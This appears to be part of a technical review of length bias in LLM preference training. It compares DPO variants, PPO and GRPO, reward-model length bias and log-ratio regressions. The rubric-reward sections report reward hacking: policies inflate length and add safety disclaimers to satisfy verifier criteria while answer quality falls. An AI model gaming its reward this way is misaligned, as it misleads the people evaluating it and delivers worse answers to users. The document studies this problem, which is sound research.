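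### What the case against the sum gets right

Several research groups have argued that DPO favours long responses because it sums over tokens, independently of any bias in the data. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO overestimates the reward of a chosen response when it is longer than the rejected one and underestimates it when it is shorter. The sum alone cannot cause this, since all the terms are zero at the start of training, but the description fits once the policy has a positive drift.

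Their test used UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 comparisons. They took one subset of 27,000 pairs in which the chosen response was always longer and another in which it was always shorter, then used DPO to train the 13-billion-parameter model Tulu2 on each. Before DPO, the model averaged 49.7 on five benchmarks. Training on the first subset raised the average to 51.0. Training on the second lowered it to 40.6, and the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 37 to 6.

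When the chosen response is always shorter, a policy can rank every pair correctly by making the tokens of both responses less likely, because the total log-probability of the longer, rejected response then falls more. That would plausibly damage the model, so the collapse doesn't show that summing over tokens favors longer responses. On this reading, DPO can use a difference in length as a shortcut in either direction, depending on the data. The subsets may also differ in content.

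Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) make a more theoretical argument in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses and find that each derivative is inversely proportional to the corresponding probability. Long responses have tiny probabilities, so the loss seems far more sensitive to them. However, training adjusts parameters, not probabilities. The chain rule multiplies each derivative by π(y|x) times the gradient of log π(y|x), and the factor π(y|x) cancels the inverse proportionality. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal in size and opposite in sign.

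The gradient of log π(y|x) is a sum over tokens. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) point out in *SimPO* that longer sequences therefore receive larger updates in DPO and can dominate training. This applies to long rejected responses as much as to long chosen ones, so it pushes the policy towards length only because chosen responses are more often the longer ones.

Ahrabian and colleagues observe that the variance of the log-ratio also grows with length. This happens even without drift. In the 60/40 example, the standard deviation is 0.2 nats for one token, 2 for 100 tokens and 4 for 400. If someone uses the log-ratio to pick the best of several responses, long ones will win too often because their scores are more spread out. They will also come last too often, so a linear regression on length would miss the problem.

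### Down-sampled KL

Unlike the explicit length penalty of Park and colleagues, which adds a term to the loss, several methods change the sum. Lu and colleagues call theirs SamPO. For each pair it takes the shorter length, T_m = min(T_w, T_l), draws that many tokens at random from each response, and puts only those tokens into the DPO loss:

gap = β ( Σ ℓ_t over T_m tokens of y_w − Σ ℓ_t over T_m tokens of y_l )

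In the arithmetic example, SamPO keeps all of the short right answer, which contributes 5 nats, and samples 100 of the long answer's 400 tokens, which together contribute 2 nats on average. The right answer now leads by 3 nats, the amount its number contributes. If the long answer is the right one, its number has a one-in-four chance of being in the sample, so the expected lead is 0.75 nats. Down-sampling removes the drift but also dilutes the contribution of the longer response's best parts.

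Lu and colleagues also tried averaging, which divides each response's sum by the response's length and multiplies the result by the mean length of the pair. SamPO's sampling is nearly equivalent in expectation, except that the multiplier is the shorter length. They prefer sampling because averaging smooths out the variation between tokens. On Tulu2, sampling gave a higher win rate, while averaging produced shorter answers.

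The main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of a stronger model. A length-controlled win rate statistically corrects for GPT-4's bias toward long answers. DPO lengthened Tulu2's average answer from 262 tokens to 372 and reached a length-controlled win rate of 15.0%. SamPO reached 17.6% with answers averaging 339 tokens, so most of the extra length remained.

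The effect on length was larger with Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's comparisons of assistant replies. The model trained with DPO averaged 250 tokens per answer and beat the starting model 74% of the time, while the one trained with SamPO averaged 113 tokens and won 83% of the time. On a summarisation dataset, SamPO training led to longer summaries than DPO (70 tokens versus 54) and a higher win rate (66% versus 61%), so removing length from the comparison does not necessarily make the text shorter. Lu and colleagues also ran a human evaluation on a 72-billion-parameter model, in which annotators accepted 78% of answers after SamPO training and 72% after DPO.

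Drift that is equal per token in both responses cancels in SamPO's loss, so the loss no longer rewards or penalises it. The log-ratio summed over a full response may therefore still contain a lot of drift. In expectation, the loss compares the two responses by their average log-ratio per token, so that average is a better guide than the sum to what SamPO learned. Even the average is not quite a reward, because the loss multiplies it by the length of the shorter response in the pair. A response's contribution therefore depends on the response it is paired with, which is not true of a Bradley-Terry reward.

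### SimPO and length-normalised DPO

SimPO drops the reference policy. Meng and colleagues define the reward of a response as its average log-probability per token, times a constant, and require the chosen response to win by a margin γ:

loss = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

where |y| is the number of tokens. Their reason is that average log-probability is close to what guides generation, while the log-ratio is not. After DPO training, almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had the rejected response ahead on average log-probability.

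Without a reference policy, dividing by length is essential. Log-probabilities are negative, so a longer response normally has a lower total, and the model must inflate the probabilities of long chosen responses to rank them above the rejected ones. When Meng and colleagues removed the division from SimPO, the length-controlled win rate of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and its answers became 26% longer, with long repetitive passages. DPO's reference term partly prevents this, because the trained and reference policies both give long text a low probability and subtracting one log-probability from the other removes most of the effect of length. On held-out responses, the rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO.

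A lower correlation did not mean shorter answers. In the four main settings, SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 4 to 6 percentage points higher than DPO's. Its answers were 13% to 26% longer than DPO's in three of those settings and 3% shorter in the fourth. On the Anthropic comparisons, however, Lu and colleagues found that SimPO's answers averaged 15 tokens and were sometimes just "Sure!"

SimPO's reward is easy to compute from the trained model alone, but the log-ratio no longer recovers it. Rearranging the definition gives

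log-ratio = |y| · (SimPO reward)/β − log π_ref(y|x),

and the last term appears nowhere in the loss. Take two 100-token responses with an average log-probability of −1 under the trained policy. SimPO gives them the same reward. If the reference policy's averages were −1.1 and −1.3, their log-ratios are 10 and 30 nats. The difference records where each response started, not how good SimPO takes it to be. SimPO also has no KL-regularised optimum for the log-ratio to approach. Meng and colleagues find that the policy stays fairly close to the reference anyway, which they attribute partly to a small learning rate.

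Length-normalised DPO (LN-DPO) keeps the reference policy and divides the log-ratio by length. Its implicit reward is

(β/|y|) · (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_T).

Meng and colleagues and Ahrabian and colleagues both tested dividing by length, with mixed results. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, it raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% on the base version of Mistral, but lowered it from 26.8% to 21.7% on the instruction-tuned version. Chosen responses were markedly longer than rejected ones in the dataset used for the base version, and about the same length in the dataset used for the instruction-tuned version. This pattern fits the view that the problem originates in the data's length bias, which the sum only passes on.

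Ahrabian and colleagues trained on one safety dataset and tested on another, searching widely over settings for each method. At their best settings, LN-DPO and SimPO produced answers 16% and 23% shorter than DPO's. Quality barely differed, with a separate reward model scoring LN-DPO 0.3% and SimPO 2.7% above DPO. KL divergence was 26% lower for LN-DPO and 21% lower for SimPO, but much of that came from the shorter answers. By the same reading of their KL figures as before, the divergence per token was 0.46 nats for DPO, 0.40 for LN-DPO and 0.47 for SimPO. Normalisation shortened the answers but didn't change the average shift per token much.

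For an LN-DPO policy that fits its data exactly, the reward is β times the log-ratio divided by length, plus a constant c for the prompt. Someone who forgets the division gets a distorted ranking. Two answers that average 0.03 nats per token are equally good according to the loss, but at 100 and 400 tokens their total log-ratios are 3 and 12 nats. The constant also changes its role. In DPO it shifts all responses to a prompt equally, whereas here

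log-ratio = |y| (r − c)/β,

so c becomes a drift of −c/β per token. The total log-ratio of an LN-DPO policy can therefore trend with length even when its reward does not.

### Discounting the extra tokens

Liu and colleagues' own method, length-desensitised DPO (LD-DPO), treats the tokens of the longer response unequally. Up to the length of the shorter response, T_m, they count in full. Beyond it, the method multiplies their log-probabilities by a factor α between 0 and 1. With the same weighting for the reference policy, the reward becomes

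β ( Σ ℓ_t for t ≤ T_m + α Σ ℓ_t for t > T_m ).

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting α = 0 ignores the extra tokens. In the arithmetic example, the long wrong answer scores 2 + 6α nats against 5 for the short right one. They tie at α = 0.5, and at α = 0.3 the right answer leads by 1.2 nats. The discount applies to content as well as padding, so a long worked solution that ends with the right number gets only 3α nats for that number.

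In six models, Liu and colleagues shortened AlpacaEval 2 answers by 8% to 39% compared with DPO, and the length-controlled win rate rose for every model. The best α was 0.3 for the chat version of Llama 2 13B, 0.5 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and 0.6 for Qwen2 7B. They take this as a sign that stronger models are less sensitive to length in DPO. Three models are weak evidence for that, and the best α also depends on how much useful content the extra tokens contain.

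In LD-DPO, a response's reward depends on the length of the response it is paired with. At α = 0.5, a 300-token response whose log-ratio grows by a steady 0.02 nats per token scores 6 nats when paired with a 400-token response, but only 4 when paired with a 100-token one. No function r(x,y) can give both values, so neither the total log-ratio nor its per-token average matches the loss's reward in both cases.

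### The same model in three comparisons

Three of the papers trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback prompts and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, so their results allow a rough check on the claims.

| Comparison | Method | Length-controlled win rate, DPO → method | Length relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | SamPO | 23.2% → 32.0% | −11% |
| Lu and colleagues | SimPO | 23.2% → 31.3% | −11% |
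| Meng and colleagues | SimPO | 40.3% → 44.7% | −3% |
| Liu and colleagues | SamPO | 40.2% → 40.8% | −6% |
| Liu and colleagues | SimPO | 40.2% → 39.1% | −5% |
| Liu and colleagues | LD-DPO | 40.2% → 44.0% | −22% |

The gain over DPO depends heavily on who ran the comparison. SamPO gains 9 percentage points in its inventors' experiments but less than 1 in those of Liu and colleagues. SimPO gains 8 points in the tests of Lu and colleagues and 4 in those of its inventors, Meng and colleagues, but scores 1 point below DPO in those of Liu and colleagues. Differences in set-up could explain some of this variation. Meng and colleagues trained on new responses from the model itself, and Liu and colleagues ran SimPO at half the learning rate that Meng and colleagues had chosen for this model. Liu and colleagues also tried ten values of α for LD-DPO but list only one setting for each of the other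 methods. Ahrabian and colleagues criticise this practice of comparing a well-tuned new method with a baseline at fixed settings, and in their own broader search the methods had similar scores.

These results date from 2024, and newer models have since surpassed the ones involved, but the problem persists. In their 2026 survey, Raheja and Pochhi credit SimPO's normalisation with addressing verbosity, yet still describe length exploitation as a problem for all preference-training methods.

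## Length in policies trained against a separate reward model

After RLHF, developers can score any response with the reward model and compare the score with the policy's log-ratio. The comparison matters because the reward model may itself score long answers higher, in which case a policy that writes long answers may accurately reflect the reward it was trained on.

### Reward models that favour length

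In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's improvement comes from longer answers. They chose three datasets that define "preferred" differently. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question is the one with more upvotes on Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each pair, using prompts designed to make one of them worse, for example by asking for an unhelpful reply.

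For each dataset, they fitted a reward model and used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model against it, generally for 150 to 200 steps at β = 0.04.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Pairs in which the longer response is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 62% | 70% | 80% |
| Mean length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
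| Mean length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |

On WebGPT, the reward model is only 6 percentage points more accurate than a rule that always picks the longer response. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' scores over five passes through the data and found that, for most pairs, the two responses' scores stayed nearly equal. Where the scores differed widely, the longer response usually had the higher one, even in pairs whose label favoured the shorter response. Length therefore seems easy for reward models to learn, as well as for policies.

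Other groups also saw answers grow. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports that PPO added 75 tokens to the average answer and DPO added 110. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), PPO pushed answers towards the maximum length the model could generate. But PPO did not lengthen answers when Singhal and colleagues used a reward model they had trained for harmlessness, whose scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length.

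### Reward gained at a fixed length

To estimate how much reward the policy gained without writing more, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket, they compared the average reward before and after PPO, then averaged the differences, giving more weight to buckets with more responses. They divided this average by the total gain to get the non-length share. They repeated the analysis on policies trained with three times the KL penalty.

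| Dataset | β | Total reward gain | Gain at fixed length | Non-length share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| WebGPT | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 15.1% |
| Stack | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| Stack | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |
| RLCD | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, nearly all the extra reward came from longer answers. On Stack, less than half of it did, partly because answers were already close to the length limit before PPO.

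We can work out what these shares would be if the policies had reached the KL-regularised optimum. Suppose that, among the reference policy's answers to a prompt, reward and length are jointly normal, and length explains a fraction R² of the variance of the reward. At the optimum,

total reward gain = Var(r)/β
gain from longer answers = R² · Var(r)/β
gain at fixed length = (1 − R²) · Var(r)/β.

The non-length share is therefore 1 − R². Now suppose training has covered a fraction a of the distance to the optimum on length and a fraction c on the rest of the reward. The share becomes

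c(1 − R²) / (aR² + c(1 − R²)),

which is below 1 − R² exactly when a is greater than c, that is, when the log-ratio overweights length.

WebGPT's 2% would match the optimum only if length explained 98% of the reward's variance, a correlation of 0.99, which seems too high for a neural reward model. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) measured correlations between 0.18 and 0.39 for three other reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, although it did not restrict the correlations to answers to a single prompt. If the correlation on WebGPT were 0.8, a share of 2% would mean the policy had moved less than 4% as far on the rest of the reward as on length. The Stack shares correspond to a correlation of about 0.67, which is more plausible.

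This is only weak evidence of overweighting on WebGPT. The average answer more than doubled in length, so few buckets contain many answers from both before and after PPO. Training also cut answers off at 156 tokens, while testing allowed 256, so a policy that had learned to write up to the training limit may simply have kept writing past it in testing. Real rewards also probably level off as answers get longer, which the normal distribution does not allow for.

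### Did policies that moved less rely more on length?

Comparing the runs at the two KL penalties gives a rough test of whether training reached the optimum, since a policy should move less under the higher penalty. At the optimum, the non-length share does not depend on β, so it should be the same in both runs on each dataset. If training stopped early and the policy learned length faster than the other features, the solved example predicts a larger non-length share at the higher penalty.

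The results differ by dataset. Stack's shares barely change, WebGPT's rises from 2% to 15%, as expected from the solved example, and RLCD's falls from 27% to 19%. The higher penalty did not shorten RLCD answers, which averaged 97 tokens against 94 at the lower penalty, so that run is a poor example of a policy that moved less.

The WebGPT change may not be reliable either, because it depends on dividing 0.03 by 0.20. Another table in the same paper implies a total gain of 0.39 at the higher penalty, which would reduce the share to about 8%. The shares have no error bars, and two penalties per dataset are too few to establish a trend.

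### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues also ran PPO with a reward based only on length. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's language models, judged the answers. With the trained reward models, PPO's answers beat the starting model's 58% of the time on WebGPT and Stack and 63% on RLCD. The length-only reward reproduced most of this improvement.

Longer answers may have been more helpful, or the simulated annotators may have favoured length. Either way, two policies with similar win rates may have learned different rewards, and comparing their log-ratios could show this. At the optimum for a length-only reward, a right and a wrong answer to the same question have equal log-ratios if they are equally long, but their log-ratios would differ if the reward also depended on correctness.

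### Which interventions worked

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO:

- tripling the KL penalty;
- standardising the reward with running averages of its mean and spread;
- skipping updates on outputs beyond a length threshold;
- adding a penalty that grows with length.

They also changed the reward model's training data in three ways. The first, balancing, removed pairs until, for each difference in length, the longer response was preferred as often as the shorter one. The second used mismatched pairs to train the reward model to rank an answer to the prompt above an answer to some other prompt. The third kept only pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence. The table gives the mean length in tokens and the win rate against standard PPO.

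| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no PPO | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Higher KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Standardised reward | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Skipping long outputs | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Balanced pairs | not reported | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
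| Mismatched pairs | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

None of the changes to PPO brought length back to the starting model's level, and all of them reduced the reward compared with standard PPO. On WebGPT, however, standardising the reward made answers 44% shorter than standard PPO's with almost no loss in win rate. Much of the length that standard PPO added on WebGPT therefore did little to raise the win rate, even with simulated annotators as judges.

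Balancing worked best on Stack, where answers became shorter than the starting model's and still beat standard PPO's. This suggests that the imbalance in the data caused much of the growth in length there. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still correlated strongly with length after balancing. Equalising the counts does not make length and quality independent, since the longer responses may still differ in content from the shorter ones.

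### Comparing the slopes

These experiments measure rewards and outputs, so they provide only indirect evidence about log-ratios. A direct test would score several responses to each prompt with the reward model and compute β times each response's log-ratio. At the KL-regularised optimum, the two numbers differ only by a constant for each prompt, so within a prompt they must increase with length at the same rate.

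If the log-ratio has the steeper slope, the policy has overshot the reward on length. If the slope is shallower, the log-ratio can still overweight length relative to the rest of the reward, so the test also needs a slope for the rest. To estimate both, one can split the reward into the part that a linear regression predicts from length and the remainder, then regress β times the log-ratio on the two parts. The coefficients estimate a and c, the fractions of the distance covered on length and on everything else. If a exceeds c, the log-ratio overweights length.

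For example, suppose the reward rises by 0.005 per token and β times the log-ratio rises by 0.004 per token. Then a is 0.8, which doesn't look like a problem by itself. But if β times the log-ratio rises by only 0.3 for each point of the remaining reward, c is 0.3. Length has then reached 80% of its final weight, and the rest of the reward only 30%. If the reward model's scores don't depend on length, a is undefined, and any slope of the log-ratio with length is overweighting.

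Both regressions must use the same responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward's linear reliance on a feature depends on both the reward and the responses used to measure it. Repeating the test on samples from the reference policy and the trained policy would also help, because the trained policy's samples can show an upward drift with length that the reference policy's samples don't.

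No one appears to have published this comparison. It would not require new training runs, because Singhal and colleagues released their reward models and policies.

### GRPO and rubric rewards

Many recent experiments replace PPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a variant that samples several responses to each prompt. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and usually dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a response gets the same advantage.

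Newer models trained this way still become wordier. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO in an RLHF setting doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on the Arena-Hard benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. Rescaling the reward to discourage length kept the answers at 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of the added length was unnecessary for the improvement.

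Answers can grow even more when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. A language model called the verifier checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, with a KL coefficient of 0.01. When GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, answers became 4.1 times as long in medicine and 2.4 times as long in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate verifier, they became 2.8 and 1.6 times as long. The other training settings were the same, so errors in the reward probably account for part of the growth, although each configuration was run only once.

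Criteria met by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. In the medical run with the stronger verifier, the share of these criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, with the largest gain for safety disclaimers (26% to 60%). On criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content, the policy fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Three judge models that compared answers without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answer on 78% of prompts.

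Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts across checkpoints and found a correlation of 0.53 between length and meeting the presence criteria, but none between length and meeting the criteria against errors. These correlations don't measure the reward's length slope, since any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides better evidence by editing the untrained model's answers and rescoring them. Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for raised the rubric reward by 22.7 points in medicine and by 10.8 to 18.9 points in science, dialogue and writing. Paraphrasing a medical answer changed its reward by about 1 point, and deleting its key advice lowered it by only 0.9. This reward tends to be higher for longer answers, so some of the growth in length under GRPO accurately reflects the reward.

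In the same work, training Qwen3-4B on the medical rubrics made its answers four times as long. Its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Halving the response limit during training made answers 42% shorter but raised that score only to 27.1. Length therefore caused little of the drop, and removing it from the log-ratio would not recover what the physicians' criteria measure.

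### Training without a KL penalty

The main runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used no KL penalty. With β = 0, there is no KL-regularised optimum, since r/β is infinite. The equation for the solved example becomes

dθ/dt = Σw, so θ(t) = tΣw.

Each feature's weight in the log-ratio is then the product of its learning speed, its weight in the reward and the training time. With speeds of 4 and 0.25 and equal weights in the reward, length always has 16 times the weight of accuracy, or 94% of the total. The slower feature would eventually catch up if β were positive, but here it never does. Σ changes in real training, so the ratio would not stay constant, but nothing in the objective moves the log-ratio towards the proportions of the reward.

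When the researchers added a penalty of 0.04, length and both quality scores returned to near the untrained model's levels. The penalty restrained the policy, but these outputs do not show whether length accounted for a smaller share of the remaining log-ratio.

### Length effects from the training algorithm

GRPO can also change length for reasons unrelated to the reward. Some versions divide each response's loss by its own length. Suppose two wrong answers have 100 and 400 tokens and both have an advantage of −1. Each token's share of the advantage is then −0.01 in the short answer and −0.0025 in the long one, so training discourages the long answer's tokens less. Consistent with this, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that wrong answers grew longer during training of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, while right answers stayed fairly stable in length.

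*Cliff* (2026) argues instead that GRPO lengthens responses only when right answers are already longer than wrong ones. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so if every token counts equally, their total over all tokens is positive only when the better responses are longer. This argument fails if the loss divides by each response's length, so the two findings may apply to different versions of GRPO. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, with a common setting for estimating advantages, PPO's loss favours shorter responses when the reward is positive and longer ones when it is negative.

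The reward still strongly affects length. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO with a final-outcome reward shrank responses almost to nothing, while a rubric reward without a length penalty made them grow without limit.

For a GRPO policy, a could exceed c because of the loss itself, even with no difference in learning speed. Repeating the run with a loss that counts every token equally would help separate the two causes. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the scale of the reward from prompt to prompt, so a and c need not equal 1 even at convergence. This doesn't affect their ratio within a prompt, so it is the better quantity to compare.

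## How much of the DPO log-ratio length explains

DPO leaves no separate reward model to compare with the log-ratio, so researchers can't compare slopes as they could after RLHF. Two 2024 studies by overlapping teams instead generated responses with a DPO policy, computed their log-ratios, and fitted a straight line of log-ratio against length. The length R² is the share of the log-ratio's variance that this line explains. Park and colleagues measured it at one model size, and Rafailov and colleagues, in their study of overoptimisation, measured it across model sizes and KL budgets.

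### A small gap in the data, a doubling in the outputs

Park and colleagues used Anthropic's comparisons of assistant replies (HH) and TL;DR, a dataset in which people compared short summaries of Reddit posts. In both datasets, the preferred responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

| Length in tokens | HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, preferred | 79.6 | 37.9 |
| Mean, rejected | 75.7 | 35.2 |
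| Median, preferred | 57 | 36 |
| Median, rejected | 51 | 34 |
| Standard deviation, preferred | 74.0 | 13.9 |
| Gap between means, in standard deviations | 0.05 | 0.20 |

They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on each dataset at β = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, then sampled 256 answers from each policy. The answers averaged about twice the length of those in the data, and many were longer than almost anything the policy had trained on. A lower β gave longer answers.

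The doubling is less surprising than it looks in the table, because the KL-regularised optimum magnifies a small gap. The earlier estimate of the increase in length, the gap divided by β, is somewhat too low when people choose decisively. If the hidden reward has a standard deviation of 1 and is jointly normal with length among the reference policy's answers to a prompt, the better of two responses wins about 73% of votes. The increase is then about 1.4 times the earlier estimate.

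At β = 0.1, the optimum would then add about 54 tokens to an HH answer and 37 to a TL;DR summary. Doubling their length adds roughly 80 and 37 tokens. The normal distribution is a poor approximation for answers this far from the average, so the close match on TL;DR is partly luck. Still, the small gap in the data could explain much of the lengthening even if training reached the optimum.

DPO does not always double the length. In a smaller experiment, Park and colleagues trained Microsoft's Phi-2, a model of about the same size, on UltraFeedback at β = 0.1. Answers grew by about 10%, from 252 tokens to 276, while the score on a multi-turn benchmark rose from 5.92 to 6.48.

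### Length R² on dataset responses and on-policy samples

Park and colleagues found little or no correlation between length and the implicit reward for responses from the dataset. The length R² of 30–46% applies only to answers sampled from the policy, in runs at β = 0.1, some of which explicitly penalized length. The pattern was similar at the other two values of β.

In a 2026 survey of evidence on reward biases, Lamparth and colleagues give a lower range for the same experiments, 19–37% in 11 of 12 penalised settings. Those 12 settings combine two datasets, three values of β and two penalty strengths, whereas the 30–46% range covers only β = 0.1 and includes runs without a penalty. The 46% figure must therefore come from an unpenalised run or from the one penalised setting outside the 19–37% range. Lamparth and colleagues did not repeat the experiments, so their range adds no independent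 evidence.

Whether 30–46% is too much depends on how well length explains the hidden reward. The assumptions behind the lengthening estimate imply a correlation between length and reward of roughly 0.07 on HH and 0.27 on TL;DR, so length would explain about 0.5% of the reward's variance on HH and 7% on TL;DR. These shares are too low because the standard deviations in the table pool responses to different prompts. If only half the variance in length is among answers to the same prompt, the shares double to 1% and 15%.

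Both estimates are well below 30%. On these assumptions, a fully optimised policy could have written summaries twice as long as the reference policy's while length explained less than a sixth of the variance in its log-ratio. On TL;DR, summaries lengthened by close to the amount expected at the optimum, but length explains a share of the log-ratio several times larger than expected.

This would be good evidence of overweighting if the R² on policy samples measured how heavily the policy had come to weight length. Park and colleagues interpret it that way, arguing that a DPO policy is the optimal solution for its own implicit reward, so any exploitation of length must come from that reward. But every policy is the KL-regularised optimum for its own implicit reward, including one that training has changed at random, so we can't conclude from their argument that DPO learned to value length.

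### What drift alone would produce

Drift alone can make log-ratios rise with length on a policy's own samples, and the earlier example of two equally good wordings lets us estimate the resulting R². Suppose every token is such a choice, the reference policy splits evenly, and training has shifted the split. If the drift per token has mean m and variance v, and length T is unrelated to the choice of wording, then

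R² = m²·Var(T) / (m²·Var(T) + v·mean(T)).

The following values use the lengths of the preferred responses in each dataset.

| Split after training | Drift per token (nats) | R² at HH lengths | R² at TL;DR lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.02 | 41% | 5% |
| 70/30 | 0.08 | 76% | 19% |
| 80/20 | 0.19 | 89% | 38% |

A slight change in wording is enough to bring the R² for HH into the range Park and colleagues report, and a larger change does the same for TL;DR. Real tokens are not independent, and policies also differ in ways that add variance unrelated to length. Still, an R² of 30–46% on policy samples is not by itself evidence that a policy favours long answers.

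The weak correlation on dataset responses helps separate drift from learning. For text sampled from the reference policy, drift lowers the log-ratio as responses get longer. Rafailov and colleagues treat preferred responses as approximate samples from the reference policy, because developers usually fine-tune the reference model on those responses before DPO. If drift were the only effect, longer dataset responses should have had clearly lower log-ratios, but Park and colleagues found a negative correlation only with a strong length penalty.

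One explanation is that the policy did learn to favour length, and that this cancelled the drift on the dataset. For small changes, drift adds about as much to the slope on policy samples as it subtracts on reference samples, so the average of the two slopes estimates the learned weight. If the slope is 0.10 nats per token on policy samples and zero on the dataset, the learned weight is about 0.05, and drift adds the other 0.05 on policy samples. The estimate is only approximate because the dataset responses are not exact samples from the reference policy.

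### One answer per prompt

The regressions also compare answers to different prompts. Park and colleagues appear to have sampled one answer for each of their 256 prompts, so each prompt's constant adds variance to the log-ratios. These constants may also correlate with length, since some prompts need much longer answers than others.

For example, one user might ask for the capital of France and another for a week's meal plan. Fine-tuning may have changed the policy's phrasing throughout the meal plan but hardly at all in the one-word answer. The meal plan would then be longer and have a higher log-ratio, even if longer meal plans for the same user did not have higher log-ratios than shorter ones.

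Lamparth and colleagues scored 64 answers to each of several hundred prompts with five reward models. The correlation between score and length had an average absolute value of 0.316 with all prompts pooled but only 0.103 within prompts, so length explained roughly 10% of the variance in the first case and 1% in the second. Log-ratios may behave differently from reward-model scores, but even with a pooled R² of 30%, the trend among answers to one prompt could be much weaker.

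### Length and win rate over two passes

In Park and colleagues' two-pass DPO run on HH, length nearly doubled in the first tenth of a pass, and the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers peaked in the same period. In a companion run with a length penalty, the win rate rose steadily throughout, so the model could still learn from the data after plain DPO stopped improving.

Early learning predicts this order, with length changing first and whatever else people value changing later or not at all. But Park and colleagues did not publish length R² by checkpoint, so the curve shows when outputs became longer but not how length's share of the log-ratio changed. Outputs could double in length early even if every feature approached its final weight at the same speed.

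The win-rate curve could also miss a modest later improvement, because with 256 comparisons a 90% interval extends about 5 percentage points either way. The paper names different versions of GPT-4 as the judge in different places. A more serious problem is that GPT-4's preference for long answers may help explain the early peak, as Park and colleagues suggest. They cite an earlier evaluation in which models' win rates correlated at 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in their responses.

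Correcting the win rate for length only partly removes the effect of length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which researchers varied only the length they told one model to write. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval still ranged from 23% to 29%.

A score that rises with length can still reflect better answers. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) trained models that handle both images and text with DPO and found a correlation of 0.97 between a method's average response length and its score for describing image content. Across individual responses from one method, the correlation was 0.50. That method also had the highest accuracy on a short-answer test, where verbosity could not help. A similar test on HH might have shown whether the early lengthening came with better content.

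### Smaller models and smaller budgets

Rafailov and colleagues examined many more policies. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the 92,000 comparisons in TL;DR, using seven values of β to set different KL budgets. Each run lasted one pass, and they saved four intermediate checkpoints as well as the final one. For the length analysis, they sampled summaries of held-out posts from each DPO policy and fitted

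log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = γ|y| + error,

where γ is the slope. They ran a separate regression for each model size and checkpoint and plotted the R² values.

The 1B model had a much higher length R² than the two larger ones, and at every size, length explained more of the log-ratio when the KL budget was small. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that both patterns arise because a model with limited capacity, whether from its size or its KL budget, extrapolates more strongly from simple features such as length.

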